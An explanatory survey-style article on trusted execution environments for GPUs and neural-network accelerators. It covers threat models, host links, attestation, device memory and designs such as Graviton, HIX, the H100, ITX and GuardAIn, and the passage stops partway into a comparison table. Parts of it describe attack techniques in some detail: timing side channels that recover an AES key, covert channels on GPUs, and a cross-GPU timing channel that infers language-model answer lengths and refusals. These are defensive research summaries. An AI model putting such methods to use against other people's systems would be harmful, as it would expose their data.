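# Trusted execution environments for GPUs and DNN accelerators: threat models, host links and trust in memory

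## What is a trusted execution environment for an accelerator, and which parts of the machine matter?

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a part of a computer that the hardware isolates from the rest, so that even whoever operates the machine cannot read or alter the code and data inside it. CPUs have had TEEs for years. An accelerator TEE extends this protection to a graphics processor (GPU) or a DNN accelerator, a chip built for neural networks, such as an NPU, TPU or IPU.

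Suppose a company has trained a language model with 30 billion parameters and wants to serve it from a rented GPU server. The weights take up 60 GB at two bytes per parameter and were expensive to train, and customers' prompts will contain private text. The server belongs to a cloud provider, whose staff control its operating system, firmware and hypervisor (the program that divides one server among several virtual machines). Some of them can also open the case. Ordinary encryption protects the weights on disk and on the network, but a processor needs them decrypted, and *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) describes data in use as the part that remained at risk until recently. The largest model developers have the same problem. According to a Chinese news report, 新浪网's *英伟达扩展机密计算服务，新增裸金属部署选项保护AI模型与数据* (2026), NVIDIA launched Confidential Bare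 Metal in October 2026 to let these developers run sensitive work on dedicated servers in other companies' data centres.

### The parts of the machine

The company's application runs on the CPU. It calls a runtime library (CUDA on NVIDIA hardware), which turns each call into GPU commands. A driver, normally part of the operating system, submits those commands and manages the GPU's memory. All data and commands between the CPU and GPU cross PCI Express (PCIe), the standard link between a processor and its add-in devices.

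The server and its GPU exchange data in two ways, and *Heterogeneous Isolated Execution for Commodity GPUs* (Jang, Tang and colleagues, 2019) describes both. With memory-mapped I/O (MMIO), the GPU's registers and memory appear among the CPU's memory addresses, and software reads or writes them as if they were ordinary memory. With direct memory access (DMA), the GPU reads or writes the server's memory without involving the CPU, which suits bulk transfers such as 60 GB of weights.

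*Graviton* (Volos, Vaswani and Bruno, 2018) describes the parts of a GPU that matter to security. Device registers switch the GPU's engines on and off. A command processor fetches commands from queues and sends each one to the relevant engine. The copy engine, or DMA engine, moves data. The compute units, which NVIDIA calls streaming multiprocessors, do the arithmetic, and a memory controller connects them to device memory through a set of caches. Page tables in device memory translate a program's addresses into physical ones. Many of the security problems arise because the driver writes those tables, so whoever controls the driver decides which program can access which memory.

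### The path of a job on an unprotected server

The weights first arrive in host memory, where the operating system, the hypervisor and any attacker-controlled peripheral with DMA can read them. The company has then lost confidentiality, the guarantee that outsiders cannot read its data. It has probably also lost integrity, the guarantee that nobody has changed the code or data, since an attacker who can write to that memory can swap the weights or insert code into the program.

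Next the driver reserves device memory and the runtime queues a copy. The runtime writes a group of commands into a buffer in host memory, then uses MMIO to update the PUT register to point to the new group. The command processor fetches the commands, and the copy engine translates the source and destination addresses and pulls the data across by DMA. An attacker on the host can do damage at this stage without touching the weights. Volos and colleagues point out that editing the commands gives the attacker control over the address of the program that the GPU will run and the parameters it receives. Anyone who can reach the slot can access the link. A PCIe bus analyser placed between host and card quietly records all the traffic, and Nertney and Mandakolathur note that such analysers are common debugging equipment.

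The host can still reach the weights once they are in device memory. Its software can read that memory over MMIO or map the company's pages into its own queue. A launch command starts the computation and carries the code's address, the entry point, the arrangement of threads and the parameters. The compute units read the weights and prompt through the caches and write the answer back to device memory. Another user's program running on the GPU at the same time may be able to observe the job or, with altered page tables, read its memory directly. An attacker with physical access can also try to probe the memory chips.

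The result returns by the same route and faces the same exposures, plus replay, which is easier to see in this direction. In a replay, an attacker saves an old result and delivers it again in place of the new one. *SoK*, a survey of 51 accelerator TEE designs by Wang, Huang and colleagues, lists replay among the attacks on a job. Encryption and checksums do not stop it, because the old message was genuine when the GPU produced it. The company also needs freshness, the assurance that data is the latest version. To provide this on a link, each end keeps its own message counter and mixes it into the encryption, so a message from an earlier count fails the receiver's check.

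### Why a CPU TEE does not cover the GPU

The natural first step is to move the application, the runtime and the driver into a confidential virtual machine (CVM), which Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP support. The CPU encrypts each CVM's memory with a key unique to that CVM and keeps the hypervisor out, so the host no longer controls the driver. But the weights cannot reach the GPU, because devices cannot access a CVM's private memory either.

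This rule does little harm for a disk or a network card, as Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025) explain in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*. Software in the CVM encrypts the data and leaves the ciphertext in a shared buffer outside the protected memory, and the device stores or sends it without decrypting it. But a GPU has to multiply the weights by numbers derived from the prompt, so both must be in plaintext in device memory while it works.

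Some cryptographic methods, of which homomorphic encryption is the best known, can compute on encrypted data. Wang and Oswald (2024), in *Confidential Computing on Heterogeneous CPU-GPU Systems*, judge TEEs to be faster and easier to deploy. However, the user of a TEE must trust its manufacturer, and it is hard to prove a TEE secure in the way one can prove properties of a cipher.

The GPU needs a key that it shares with the CVM, and memory for plaintext that the host cannot read. Nertney (2023), in *Confidential Compute on NVIDIA Hopper H100*, describes how data moves between the CVM and the H100, a datacentre GPU. The CVM encrypts the data and places it in a bounce buffer, a region of unprotected host memory that both the CVM and the GPU can access. The GPU copies the data in, decrypts it and computes, then encrypts the result and writes it to the buffer for the CVM. The host can still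 copy or modify the buffer's contents, but a copy yields only ciphertext, and the receiver's integrity check detects changes. In confidential-computing mode, the GPU also blocks the host's PCIe requests to protected GPU memory and most GPU registers.

A shared key gives little protection if a dishonest operator has routed the job to software that imitates a GPU, or to a real GPU with modified firmware. The defence is attestation, in which the device uses a key rooted in the chip to sign a report identifying itself and the firmware it is running. Gu and colleagues reconstructed how the H100 does this. NVIDIA fuses a unique secret into each chip during manufacture. At start-up the GPU combines that secret with measurements of its firmware to derive a signing key, which it uses to sign a report of 64 records, each containing a hash of some component or setting. A verifier inside the CVM follows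 the chain of certificates up to NVIDIA's root, checks with NVIDIA whether it has revoked any of them, and compares the hashes with reference values that NVIDIA publishes. A careful customer releases the weights only after all these checks succeed.

Attestation identifies the components the company is relying on but does not make them trustworthy. The trusted computing base (TCB) consists of every component that must behave correctly for the protection to hold. For this job, it includes the CPU and its security firmware, all the software in the CVM, including NVIDIA's driver, and the GPU with its firmware. It excludes the host's operating system and hypervisor. The CVM holds the weights before the transfer and has full power to configure the GPU, so a break-in there also undoes the GPU's protection, as Gu and colleagues stress. A smaller TCB usually leaves fewer places for bugs, though Wang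 and Oswald think it unreasonable to rank two designs by TCB size alone.

The TCB may include the memory chips and the wires that lead to them, depending on the design and on where the chips are.

### Four places where the data can live

On-chip SRAM, which makes up the registers and caches, is on the same piece of silicon as the compute units, and its wiring never leaves the chip. It is fast but very small. Wang and Oswald list 50 MB of level-2 cache for the H100, compared with 80 GB of device memory. The example company's 60 GB of weights are 1,200 times the size of that cache. A conventional model uses all its weights to produce each token (a word or fragment of a word), so the GPU has to fetch them from DRAM repeatedly. At any moment nearly all of the company's secrets are in DRAM, and during operation all of them cross the wires between DRAM and the processor many times a second.

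High-bandwidth memory (HBM) puts the DRAM in the same package as the processor. Manufacturers stack several DRAM dies and set the stack beside the processor on a silicon interposer, a slab of silicon with dense, very short wiring. VentureBeat puts the resulting bandwidth at about 8 TB/s per GPU in NVIDIA's GB300 systems and about 22 TB/s for the newer Rubin. At 8 TB/s, reading 60 GB once takes about 7.5 milliseconds. Signals between the processor and memory never leave the package, which is the main reason many designers consider it safe to leave data in this memory unencrypted.

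GDDR, the usual memory of graphics cards, comes as separate chips soldered onto the circuit board around the GPU. Signals between the GPU and these chips leave the GPU's package and run along copper traces on the board. Volos and colleagues describe the same sort of wiring between a CPU and its memory as easy to snoop on and tamper with. Still, GDDR is connected only to the GPU, so host software can reach it only through the GPU, which can block the access.

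In phones, most laptops and many edge devices, the accelerator has no DRAM of its own. It sits on the same die or in the same package as the CPU and uses the same DDR or LPDDR chips. Its requests travel over wiring inside the processor to a memory controller it shares with the CPU, and usually then to separate memory chips. This memory is exposed to physical attacks much as GDDR is. It is also exposed to software attacks, because the host's operating system manages it and addresses it directly. Wang and colleagues therefore consider attacks by host software more feasible on these accelerators than on GPUs with dedicated memory.

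A single machine can combine these categories. CRN Asia's *Nvidia touts new storage platform, confidential computing for Vera Rubin NVL72* reports that NVIDIA's Vera CPU has 1.5 TB of LPDDR5X and a chip-to-chip link that supports coherent memory with the GPUs. Coherent means that both processors work from one consistent view of the data. The Rubin GPUs on the other end of that link have HBM4, the current generation of stacked memory, according to NVIDIA. A model's weights on such a system could be in the GPU's package or beside the CPU, and the wires between the weights and the processor would be quite different in each case.

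### From Graviton to Hopper

Formal research on accelerator TEEs began in 2018 with Graviton, a design by Volos and colleagues. They proposed changing the GPU's command processor so that every memory allocation would go through it and the driver could no longer edit page tables on its own. They did not change the compute cores or the memory controller. No GPU had the necessary hardware, so they emulated it on NVIDIA Titan cards and measured a slowdown of 17 to 33 per cent, mostly from encrypting and decrypting traffic.

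A year later, Jang and colleagues tried to avoid changing the GPU at all. Their system, HIX, moved the driver into an enclave of SGX, Intel's older form of TEE, which protects a single process. It also altered the CPU and the PCIe routing so that only this enclave could reach the GPU. The average slowdown was 26 per cent, again on an emulated machine. HIX did not protect against someone tapping the link or the GPU's memory, as one would expect when the GPU itself cannot encrypt anything.

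Of the 51 designs in the survey by Wang and colleagues, 41 date from 2022 or later. Before Hopper, NVIDIA strengthened its firmware protection with each generation. According to Nertney, the V100 authenticated its firmware, the T4 also encrypted it, and the Ampere generation added an external chip to check it. Hopper was the first GPU family to support a TEE, according to *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs* (2024). Early access opened in July 2023, and general release followed in February 2024. By August 2025, NVIDIA (2025) also supported the mode on the Blackwell B200, which has HBM, and the RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell Server Edition, which has GDDR7. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* now also lists Rubin, and the Vera Rubin NVL72 extends the protected area from one GPU to a whole rack.

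## Which attackers do GPU and DNN accelerator designs defend against?

A threat model sets out what an attacker can do and which components the designer trusts. Since Graviton, designers of accelerator TEEs have largely agreed on one. They assume the attacker runs the server and so controls the operating system, the hypervisor, most of the firmware and any other device that can reach host memory by DMA. The attacker can also access the PCIe slot and record, alter, drop or resend whatever crosses the link.

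Any design that builds on a CPU TEE has to trust the CPU's own security firmware, such as Arm's secure monitor or AMD's SEV firmware. This firmware isolates the protected software from the host, and an attacker who controlled it could turn that isolation off. Of the 51 designs that Wang and colleagues surveyed, 42 build on a CPU TEE. The PCIe part of the threat model applies to the 34 designs for accelerators that are separate from the CPU. The other 17 are for accelerators integrated with the CPU, mostly in phones and edge devices.

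A cloud company can lose control of its hypervisor, so even a customer who trusts the company has reason to treat the hypervisor as a possible attacker. On 6 December 2026 the South Korean provider NHN Cloud announced that outsiders had entered its service and installed malicious code. 央视's *英伟达GPU，被曝存在安全漏洞* (2026), a report from the Chinese state broadcaster, dates the first attempt to about 5:25 a.m. on 29 November, against the company's data centre in Gwangju. According to 钛媒体's *英伟达GPU被曝存在漏洞*, the intruders used flaws in some NVIDIA GPU drivers to break into the hypervisor, and some customers' virtual servers showed traces of outbound communication. NHN Cloud said at first that it had confirmed no leak of personal data. Three days later 차 (2026), in *NHN클라우드 해킹에…고객사 ‘연쇄 경고등’*, reported that the break-in had led to a large leak at one customer, NHN Payco.

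CVMs are designed to keep out this kind of intruder, though 钛媒体 does not mention whether any of the affected customers used them. But the intruders came in through GPU driver code, and on an H100 in confidential mode the driver runs inside the CVM and is part of the TCB. Moving a faulty driver into the CVM removes it from the host's control but does not fix the fault.

### Attacks on the task, the environment and authenticity

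Wang and colleagues distinguish 16 ways an attacker can reach a job. Eight target the task, six target the accelerator's environment and two target authenticity. Ten of the 16 become possible only after the job has moved from host memory to the accelerator.

The task consists of the code, the inputs and parameters, and the associated bookkeeping, such as page tables and pointers to buffers. Many of these attacks simply steal data from memory. An attacker can replay inputs as well as results. If the host resubmits an old encrypted input, the model will return a correct result for that input instead of the current one. One of the eight routes requires no control of the host, because another tenant whose program shares the accelerator can use it.

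The environment consists of the driver and other accelerator software, the MMIO registers and the hardware itself. An attacker who controls the driver can map the results buffer to unprotected memory. The accelerator then computes correctly but delivers its results to the host in plaintext, so the attacker doesn't have to break any encryption. Changing the page-table base register has a similar effect because it replaces all the mappings at once.

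Putting the driver inside the TEE stops the host from rewriting it, but the protected software still depends on the host for some information. In an Iago attack, hostile software answers a request from protected software with a false value. For example, it might supply the wrong address for the victim's page table, causing the TEE to protect the wrong memory region.

The host can also reorder, repeat or drop steps of a job. Wang and colleagues criticize Graviton for authenticating commands, such as a memory copy, one at a time, because a neural network runs as a long sequence in which each layer needs the previous layer's output. They argue that a host could inject or reorder operations and still pass the checks on individual commands.

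In an attack on authenticity, the attacker substitutes one component for another. The CVM may receive the wrong model or data before the job starts, or the host may later route the job to an emulated device. Attestation should expose the substitution, but it has to cover the small processors inside the accelerator too. Wang and colleagues cite MOLE, a 2025 attack that plants malicious firmware in a GPU's microcontroller. It works against designs that leave the GPU driver outside the TEE, and it lets the attacker steal or alter the data the TEE was supposed to protect.

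One of the parties to the job may also help the attacker. For example, a data owner could collude with the cloud provider to steal the model owner's weights. A design that treats everyone outside the host as a single honest user would not defend against this.

### Where the controlling logic sits

Every design has a component that decides who may use the accelerator and coordinates the encryption and checks. In 31 of the 51 designs, including Graviton and the H100, this component is in the accelerator or in extra hardware attached to it. Another 16, including HIX, place it in privileged software or firmware on the CPU. The remaining four split it between the CPU side and the accelerator side. Three of these, from Arm, AMD and Intel, use TDISP, a PCIe standard for admitting a device into a CVM's trusted boundary. The fourth, sNPU, is an academic design for RISC-V processors.

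A design run from the CPU fails if its monitor or secure hypervisor fails. Designs run from the accelerator rely on hardware that the host cannot reprogram, and nine of those 31 use no CPU TEE. Neither approach protects against physical access by itself. Wang and colleagues think designers underestimate physical attackers, and they find that missing encryption affects 30 of the 51 designs.

### Denial of service and opened chips

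Threat models for accelerator TEEs conventionally exclude denial of service. An operator can always cut the power, so no TEE can guarantee availability against one, and the customer has to rely on a contract for that. The exclusion should not cover a host that silently drops one step of a job and lets the rest run, because the customer then receives a wrong result that looks complete, which is an integrity failure.

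The exclusion is harder to justify when the attacker is another customer. In *Dissecting the GPU Load/Store Unit and Exposing Its Security Risks*, Han and Talbot (2026) studied the load/store unit, which handles nearly all memory instructions in each streaming multiprocessor of an NVIDIA GPU. They found that on the A100 and H100, a warp (a group of 32 threads that run together) that keeps this unit full can make a warp from a later program wait about 32,768 cycles for each load.

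NVIDIA's Multi-Process Service lets programs from different processes run on one GPU at the same time. In tests under this service, a single attacking warp slowed a matrix multiplication from NVIDIA's library by a factor of 750 on the A100 and 557 on the H100. The attack needed no special privileges, but the warp had to start before the victim and share a multiprocessor with it. On the older V100, the same attack slowed the job by less than a factor of four. NVIDIA's Multi-Instance GPU feature stops the attack by giving each tenant its own multiprocessors.

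Designers also assume that nobody opens the chip's package. They have little choice, because the package holds the secrets that all the other protections depend on. An attacker who extracted the fused secret behind one H100's attestation key could make an emulated device pass for that card until NVIDIA revoked its certificate. Designers are therefore assuming that such an extraction would cost more than the data is worth. Wang and colleagues similarly rate the physical threat to memory stacked inside the package as minimal.

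### Side channels

A side channel reveals information through a by-product of a computation, most often the time it takes. Wang and colleagues' 16 routes do not include timing or power consumption, and designers commonly put both out of scope. Two papers from November 2026 show what an unprivileged program can learn from timing alone.

Han and Talbot worked out how long a load takes. Each multiprocessor's on-chip memory has 32 banks. If the threads of a warp want different words from the same bank, the hardware serves them one after another. It also has to check whether each cache line is present, and it spreads the lines over four lookup units according to their addresses. For a four-byte load from global memory that finds its data in the first-level cache, the time on an A100 or H100 is

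latency in cycles = 32 + (T − 1) + 2(b − 1)

where T is the number of lines sent to the busiest lookup unit and b is the number of different words wanted from the busiest bank. A load with no conflicts takes 32 cycles, and the worst case takes 125. The addresses therefore affect the time, and if a secret affects the addresses, the time carries information about the secret.

The AES cipher is one such case. In a common implementation, the last round looks up values in a table at positions that depend on the key. The attacker submits plaintexts and collects the ciphertexts and timings. For each key byte, the attacker calculates how many conflicts each of the 256 possible values would have caused, then keeps the value whose predictions correlate best with the measured times. On the H100, Han and Talbot recovered the whole 16-byte key from 25 million samples using bank conflicts. They needed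 one million samples using the lookup units, with the table laid out to remove bank conflicts.

They took their timings directly from the GPU program, without noise from a network or a busy server, so an attacker on a real system would need more samples. They did not try to steal a model. The large multiplications in an ordinary neural network read the same addresses whatever the weights and prompts contain, so this method would reveal little about them. Code whose memory accesses depend on private data is more exposed.

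The same contention can carry messages between two programs that are not allowed to communicate. Han and Talbot reached 44 megabits per second on the H100, with an error rate below 1 per cent, and 20 megabits per second on the V100. The attack requires a cooperating sender inside the protected job, such as a tampered library.

Han and Talbot report no tests with confidential computing enabled, and neither the V100 nor the A100 supports it. Encrypting the PCIe link would be unlikely to help, because the delays arise inside the chip, where the data is in plaintext. Exclusive use of the GPU would help much more, because the slowdown and the covert channel both require a second program on the same multiprocessor.

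Even with exclusive use of a GPU, two GPUs in one server still send their traffic through the same host memory. In *A Footprint-Sensitive Cross-GPU Timing Channel Through the Shared Host Memory Subsystem*, Song, Cao and colleagues (2026) placed an attacker on one GPU and a victim on another. The attacker repeatedly reads its own buffer in host memory and times the reads. When the victim's GPU writes to host memory, its traffic competes for the same memory controller and slows the attacker's reads.

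The delay depends mainly on how many memory pages the victim touches. At a fixed 4 GB/s, the attacker's reads took a median of 80 nanoseconds longer when the victim's transfer was spread over many pages than when it reused a small region, and the attacker could tell the two cases apart perfectly. Song and colleagues trace this to the IOMMU, the hardware that translates device addresses into host memory addresses. It caches recent translations, but a victim that touches many pages overflows this small cache and forces extra reads of the translation tables in memory. The signal disappeared when they turned the IOMMU off and returned when they turned it back on. A victim on a different memory controller changed the attacker's read time by less than a nanosecond.

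With this signal they estimated the length of each of a language model's answers. Across five models of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, the estimates had a correlation of 0.99 with the true ranking of lengths. They could also tell whether a model had refused a request, with a balanced accuracy of up to 0.955, if its refusals were shorter than its normal answers. A refusal reveals something about the content of a private prompt.

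The attack works only on a model that sends data to host memory continuously during generation, such as one partly offloaded to the CPU. A production serving system with short bursts of traffic leaked too little to use. The full attack also failed on about a third of new victim processes. Placing tenants on separate memory controllers nearly removes the signal.

Song and colleagues list no confidential-computing mode among the settings of their test machines, which had RTX 6000 Ada and RTX PRO Blackwell cards. The effect of such a mode is hard to guess. It would send the victim's data through a bounce buffer in host memory, and encryption would not hide when those transfers start and stop. But a small buffer that the CVM reuses touches few pages, and Song and colleagues found almost no signal in that case.

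A hostile host would hardly need this technique. It can observe the size and timing of encrypted messages as they arrive in the bounce buffer, which may be enough to estimate the length of an answer. A company that considers the length of its answers sensitive should pad them or send them at fixed intervals, whatever TEE it uses.

### Six designs compared

Besides Graviton, HIX and the H100, the table covers ITX for Graphcore's IPU and two academic designs, GuardNN for DNN accelerators and TNPU for an NPU that shares memory with the CPU. The entries on host software, PCIe and device memory come mainly from the comparisons by Wang and colleagues. "Hostile" means the design assumes an attacker may control the component or access the data in it.

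| Design | Host software | PCIe | Device memory | Side channels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graviton (2018) | Hostile; an SGX enclave protects the application | Hostile; data and commands encrypted | On-package memory trusted and left in plaintext | No defence listed |
| HIX (2019) | Hostile, except for the GPU driver inside an SGX enclave | Host software blocked; physical tapping not covered | Plaintext, open to physical probing | No defence listed |
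| NVIDIA H100 (2023) | Hostile outside the CVM | Hostile; data encrypted | On-package memory trusted and left in plaintext | No defence listed; Han and Talbot found timing channels but report no test in confidential mode |
| Graphcore ITX (2023) | Hostile; no CPU TEE needed | Hostile; data encrypted | Plaintext; physical threat rated minimal | No defence listed |
| GuardNN (2022) | Hostile; no CPU TEE needed | Listed as lacking link encryption | Hostile; encrypted and checked | No defence listed |
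| TNPU (2022) | Hostile, except for software inside an SGX enclave | Does not apply, as the NPU is integrated with the CPU | Hostile; encrypted and checked | No defence listed |

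## Where can the protection against the host be placed?

On an ordinary server, the host runs the driver that controls the accelerator. A designer who distrusts the host can make the accelerator check the driver's requests, move the driver into a TEE, or put a separate controller in front of the accelerator. Another option for neural-network chips is to have a compiler plan the whole job in advance, which is often possible, and have the chip reject anything outside the plan.

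### Graviton: the GPU checks its driver

Graviton leaves the untrusted driver on the host and lets it choose where each piece of data goes in device memory. The command processor, which alone can write the page tables, checks every request against a record of who owns which page.

The protected unit is a secure context, a group of GPU resources such as memory and command queues that is tied to one customer's key pair. The customer's application and the CUDA runtime run inside a CPU TEE, which keeps the private key. In the design by Volos and colleagues, the runtime first sends the public key to the GPU through the driver. The command processor generates a session key, encrypts it with that public key and puts it in a signed report with a hash of the public key, the firmware version and a flag showing whether debugging is on. The signing key traces back to a secret fused into the chip. The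 driver carries the report back but cannot decrypt the session key. If the driver had substituted its own public key, the hash would not match and the runtime would stop.

From then on the runtime encrypts every command with AES-GCM, which also produces a message authentication code (MAC), a short keyed checksum that reveals any alteration. Each command queue has a message counter, which reveals whether the driver has dropped, repeated or reordered commands. This weakens Wang and colleagues' objection about reordered commands, though it may still hold for a job that spreads its work over several queues, since each queue has its own counter.

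Graviton divides device memory into three regions. The host can read and write the unprotected region, which holds data such as synchronization buffers. The driver can allocate memory in the protected region but cannot read it. Only the command processor can access the hidden region, where it keeps the session keys and the ownership table. For each 4 KB page, the table records which queue owns the page, whether it is free, how many queues share it and whether it is locked.

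Suppose the company from the earlier example needs memory for its weights. The driver picks some pages and asks the command processor to map them. The command processor checks that they are free, marks them as mapped and locked, writes the page table and flushes old address translations. It returns a summary of the mapping with a MAC made from the session key, which the runtime checks before sending any data. If the driver later tries to map one of those pages for another customer, the table shows a different owner and the command fails.

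The runtime releases the memory by clearing the pages and supplying a MAC that authorizes the change. A crashed application cannot do this, so Graviton also lets the driver destroy a whole context without this authorization. The command processor then wipes the pages before anyone can reuse them, so a hostile driver can end a job but cannot read its data.

The driver has no session key, so it cannot put mapping requests in the customer's own queue. It sends them through a separate queue, which the command processor bars from the copy and compute engines.

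The ownership table takes eight bytes per page, or about 0.2 per cent of device memory, which would be some 160 MB on an 80 GB card. Moving data adds more overhead. Graviton loads a small decryption program onto the GPU, confirms its hash, and uses it to check and decrypt each transfer. Doing this in software raised the time to copy 64 MB from 11 milliseconds to 177.

Volos and colleagues reported a slowdown of 17 to 33 per cent, but they emulated the new commands by having the GPU interrupt the host. They did not run the application inside SGX, so the figures exclude any slowdown from SGX itself. The 17 per cent figure, for training an image classifier, also assumes a hardware decryption engine that the test card did not have. Without it, the classifier's initialization, testing and training phases slowed by 73, 57 and 53 per cent.

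Most of the training overhead came from checking commands, because the classifier launches many short GPU programs and each protected launch took 9.2 microseconds. These checks added almost no time to an option-pricing program that ran one long computation per batch. Its 26 per cent slowdown came mainly from creating the context and loading the code. A hardware engine would remove most of the time these checks take, but the emulation also exaggerates some delays, so the real overhead could be higher or lower than the published range.

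### HIX: the driver moves into an enclave

HIX uses an unmodified GPU, which accepts commands from any software that can reach its registers. Jang and colleagues therefore added two CPU instructions, one to reserve the GPU for the SGX enclave that holds the driver and one to record the addresses of the GPU's registers and memory.

The CPU keeps a protected record of the enclave's identity and the permitted addresses. When a program uses one of those addresses, the hardware that reads the page tables checks the request against this record before accepting the translation. The operating system can still edit its page tables, but an altered entry fails the check.

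The operating system could also leave the page tables alone and reroute the PCIe packets, since ordinary system software can rewrite the device registers that determine where packets go. HIX freezes these settings when the enclave claims the GPU, and the PCIe root complex, which connects the CPU to the devices, discards any later attempt to change them. The enclave then measures the GPU's BIOS and resets the GPU to clear any malicious code. If the operating system kills the enclave, the GPU stays locked until someone shuts the machine down and starts it again.

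In HIX, bulk data still passes through memory that the operating system controls. The customer's enclave, the driver's enclave and the GPU agree on a common key, so the customer encrypts the data once and the GPU decrypts it on arrival. HIX protects commands with access control instead of encryption, so it cannot stop someone from injecting packets into the PCIe slot.

HIX could protect other PCIe accelerators without changing them, an advantage over Graviton. However, it requires a driver inside the TCB, along with modified address translation and PCIe hardware in the CPU.

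Jang and colleagues tested HIX in a virtual machine that emulated the new CPU features and controlled a real GTX 580 with 1.5 GB of memory. The slowdown averaged about 26 per cent but varied widely. Multiplying two 11,264 by 11,264 matrices took 6.3 per cent longer, while a pathfinding benchmark that copied 256 MB to the GPU and did little computation on it took about two and a half times as long. A few small benchmarks ran faster than on the unprotected system because HIX spent slightly less time on initialization.

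### A controller between the host and the accelerator

A cloud provider with racks of ordinary accelerators may not want to change the GPU or the CPU. *Enabling Rack-scale Confidential Computing using Heterogeneous Trusted Execution Environment* (Zhu, Hou and colleagues, 2020) proposed HETEE for this situation. *T-Edge* (2024) describes HETEE as a rack-scale server of off-the-shelf GPUs and other accelerators, with a security controller on the PCIe fabric that isolates jobs and provides attestation. A tamper-resistant chassis detects and responds to intrusions.

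An earlier preprint, *Enabling Privacy-Preserving, Compute- and Data-Intensive Computing using Heterogeneous Trusted Execution Environment* (2019), describes a prototype. An FPGA board (a board with a reprogrammable chip) served as the controller, and a PCIe switch linked it to the host and four GPUs. The board's two Arm cores ran Linux and the accelerators' software stack at 600 MHz. The host only exchanged tasks and data with the controller. This design removes the host's software from the TCB but adds another operating system and the full accelerator stack. The prototype used a simpler switch than the one planned for the finished machine, so it tested performance more than the final hardware.

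This approach depends on the chassis, because ordinary accelerators may have no memory encryption or other physical protection, and an attacker who connected two of them directly would bypass the controller. Dhar, Sridhara and colleagues (2022), in *Empowering Data Centers for Next Generation Trusted Computing*, also found problems of scale. A single controller that handles all traffic becomes a bottleneck, and it has a limited number of physical connections. Beyond a single rack, controllers have to coordinate their records of which customer has which device. They also have to check device firmware, because a hypervisor can reconfigure or reflash an accelerator after it starts.

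They propose a hybrid in which accelerators with their own TEEs communicate directly and only older ones sit behind a controller. Two customers cannot share an older device. In simulation, one controller could support 912 nodes running inference at full bandwidth, and data-centre workloads slowed by 0.42 to 8 per cent.

ccAI, a 2025 design, also places its protection outside the accelerator. Wang and colleagues list it as suitable for general accelerators and for any CPU whose TEE encrypts memory, whereas HETEE works with or without a CPU TEE. ccAI therefore adds the CPU's security firmware to the TCB. In return, its controller presumably does not have to run the accelerator's entire software stack.

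### ITX: the compiler fixes the job in advance

Graphcore's IPU takes far fewer instructions from the host than a GPU does. The GC200 has 1,472 tiles, each with a processor core and its own SRAM, for a total of about 900 MB. The compiler assigns every piece of work to a tile and decides when the tiles exchange data, so the compiled program already contains the whole flow of the computation. *Confidential Computing within an AI Accelerator* (Vaswani, Volos and colleagues, 2023) uses this property to build ITX, which needs no CPU TEE.

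The model developer compiles the job on a trusted machine, encrypts it and writes a manifest that describes it. Data owners encrypt their data with their own keys. Everything then goes to the untrusted server, whose software asks the IPU to enter a trusted mode. In this mode the host cannot access the tiles' memory or the configuration registers, and leaving the mode requires a reset that wipes the memory. A security microcontroller on the board signs a report covering the manifest and the state of the chip. Each party checks the report before sending its key to the microcontroller, and can then go offline.

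The host still supplies encrypted data, in frames of up to 1 KB. Each frame carries a number that the compiler derives from the data stream and the frame's position in it. The receiving tile can compute the next expected number, so an old or misplaced frame fails the check even if its MAC is valid. The IPU's compiler fixes the whole sequence before the job begins, whereas a GPU has to keep a running counter because its software generates commands at run time.

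The hardware changes are the trusted mode, the microcontroller and encryption engines that match the speed of the PCIe link. The additions to the IPU occupy less than 1 per cent of the chip. The customer also has to trust the compiler to translate the model correctly, though several parties can each compile the same source and compare the results.

Vaswani and colleagues had the chip manufactured and tested it on a development board, which gives stronger evidence than an emulation would. Training the image model ResNet-110 took 1,123 seconds instead of 1,089, a slowdown of 3 per cent. The much smaller ResNet-20 slowed by 58 per cent. Nearly all the overhead came from setting up and closing the protected session, and encryption during the run contributed only 4 per cent of it. The set-up time would hardly affect a training run of several weeks.

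The prototype used only one IPU, could not resume securely from a checkpoint and did not hash the program after decrypting it. The microcontroller was a separate chip, so the customer had to trust the wires on the board, and the links between IPUs had no encryption. Those links would matter for a large language model, because holding 60 GB of weights in SRAM would take at least 67 of these chips. The tests give little indication of how ITX would perform at that size.

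### GuardAIn: new firmware on an existing NPU

Huawei's *GuardAIn* (Dhar, Thorens et al., 2025) works without a CPU TEE or new hardware. It modifies the firmware and software of the Ascend 910A, an NPU with its own high-bandwidth memory. Only the NPU is in the TCB, while the driver, the runtime and PyTorch stay on the hostile host.

The host copies the encrypted model and data into the NPU's memory and requests a run. Before decrypting anything, the NPU's firmware removes the address mappings that let the host access that memory and waits for confirmation that they are gone. It then decrypts the model and data in place, runs the model, encrypts the result with the data owner's key and restores the host's access only to the memory that holds the result. The model can stay decrypted for later requests, in memory the host cannot access.

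The host could still attack by changing the tasks the NPU runs. The NPU receives a model as a list of tasks, each pointing to the address of some code, such as a matrix multiplication. The host's runtime writes this list, so it could insert a task that copies the weights into the output. To prevent this, the model's owner computes a MAC for each piece of code and another for the whole sequence. After the host has loaded the code, the data owner computes a MAC over the list of addresses. The NPU checks the addresses in its queue against that MAC, then decrypts the code at each address and checks that the pieces and their order match what the model's owner approved. An inserted copy task would change the list, so the run would stop. The firmware also rejects an output buffer that overlaps memory already in use.

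Dhar and colleagues measured the slowdown on a real NPU. For GPT-Neo, a small language model with 125 million parameters, the slowdown fell from 16 per cent with a 50-token prompt to 0.91 per cent with a prompt of about 2,000 tokens. It was generally below 0.1 per cent for Llama models with 7 to 13 billion parameters, because arithmetic takes up much more of their running time than encryption. These figures exclude loading, which took 50 to 71 per cent longer for GPT-Neo with protection, an increase of only 0.17 seconds. A provider that keeps a model in memory loads it only once, but one that often swaps models would incur the delay each time.

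The host can still see the structure of the model, though not its weights. GuardAIn also serves one customer on one NPU, and a 32 GB card cannot hold the example company's model. Splitting the model across several NPUs would mean encrypting the traffic between them. That link carries 60 gigabytes per second (480 gigabits), while GuardAIn's software encryption peaks at 6.1. Dhar and colleagues accept that the encryption would need dedicated hardware.

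### Fixed schedules and general-purpose GPUs

| Design | Controlling logic | Hardware change | Trusted outside the accelerator | Test and slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graviton | GPU command processor | Command processor and PCIe control logic | CPU TEE with the application and runtime | Emulated commands on a real GPU; 17–33% |
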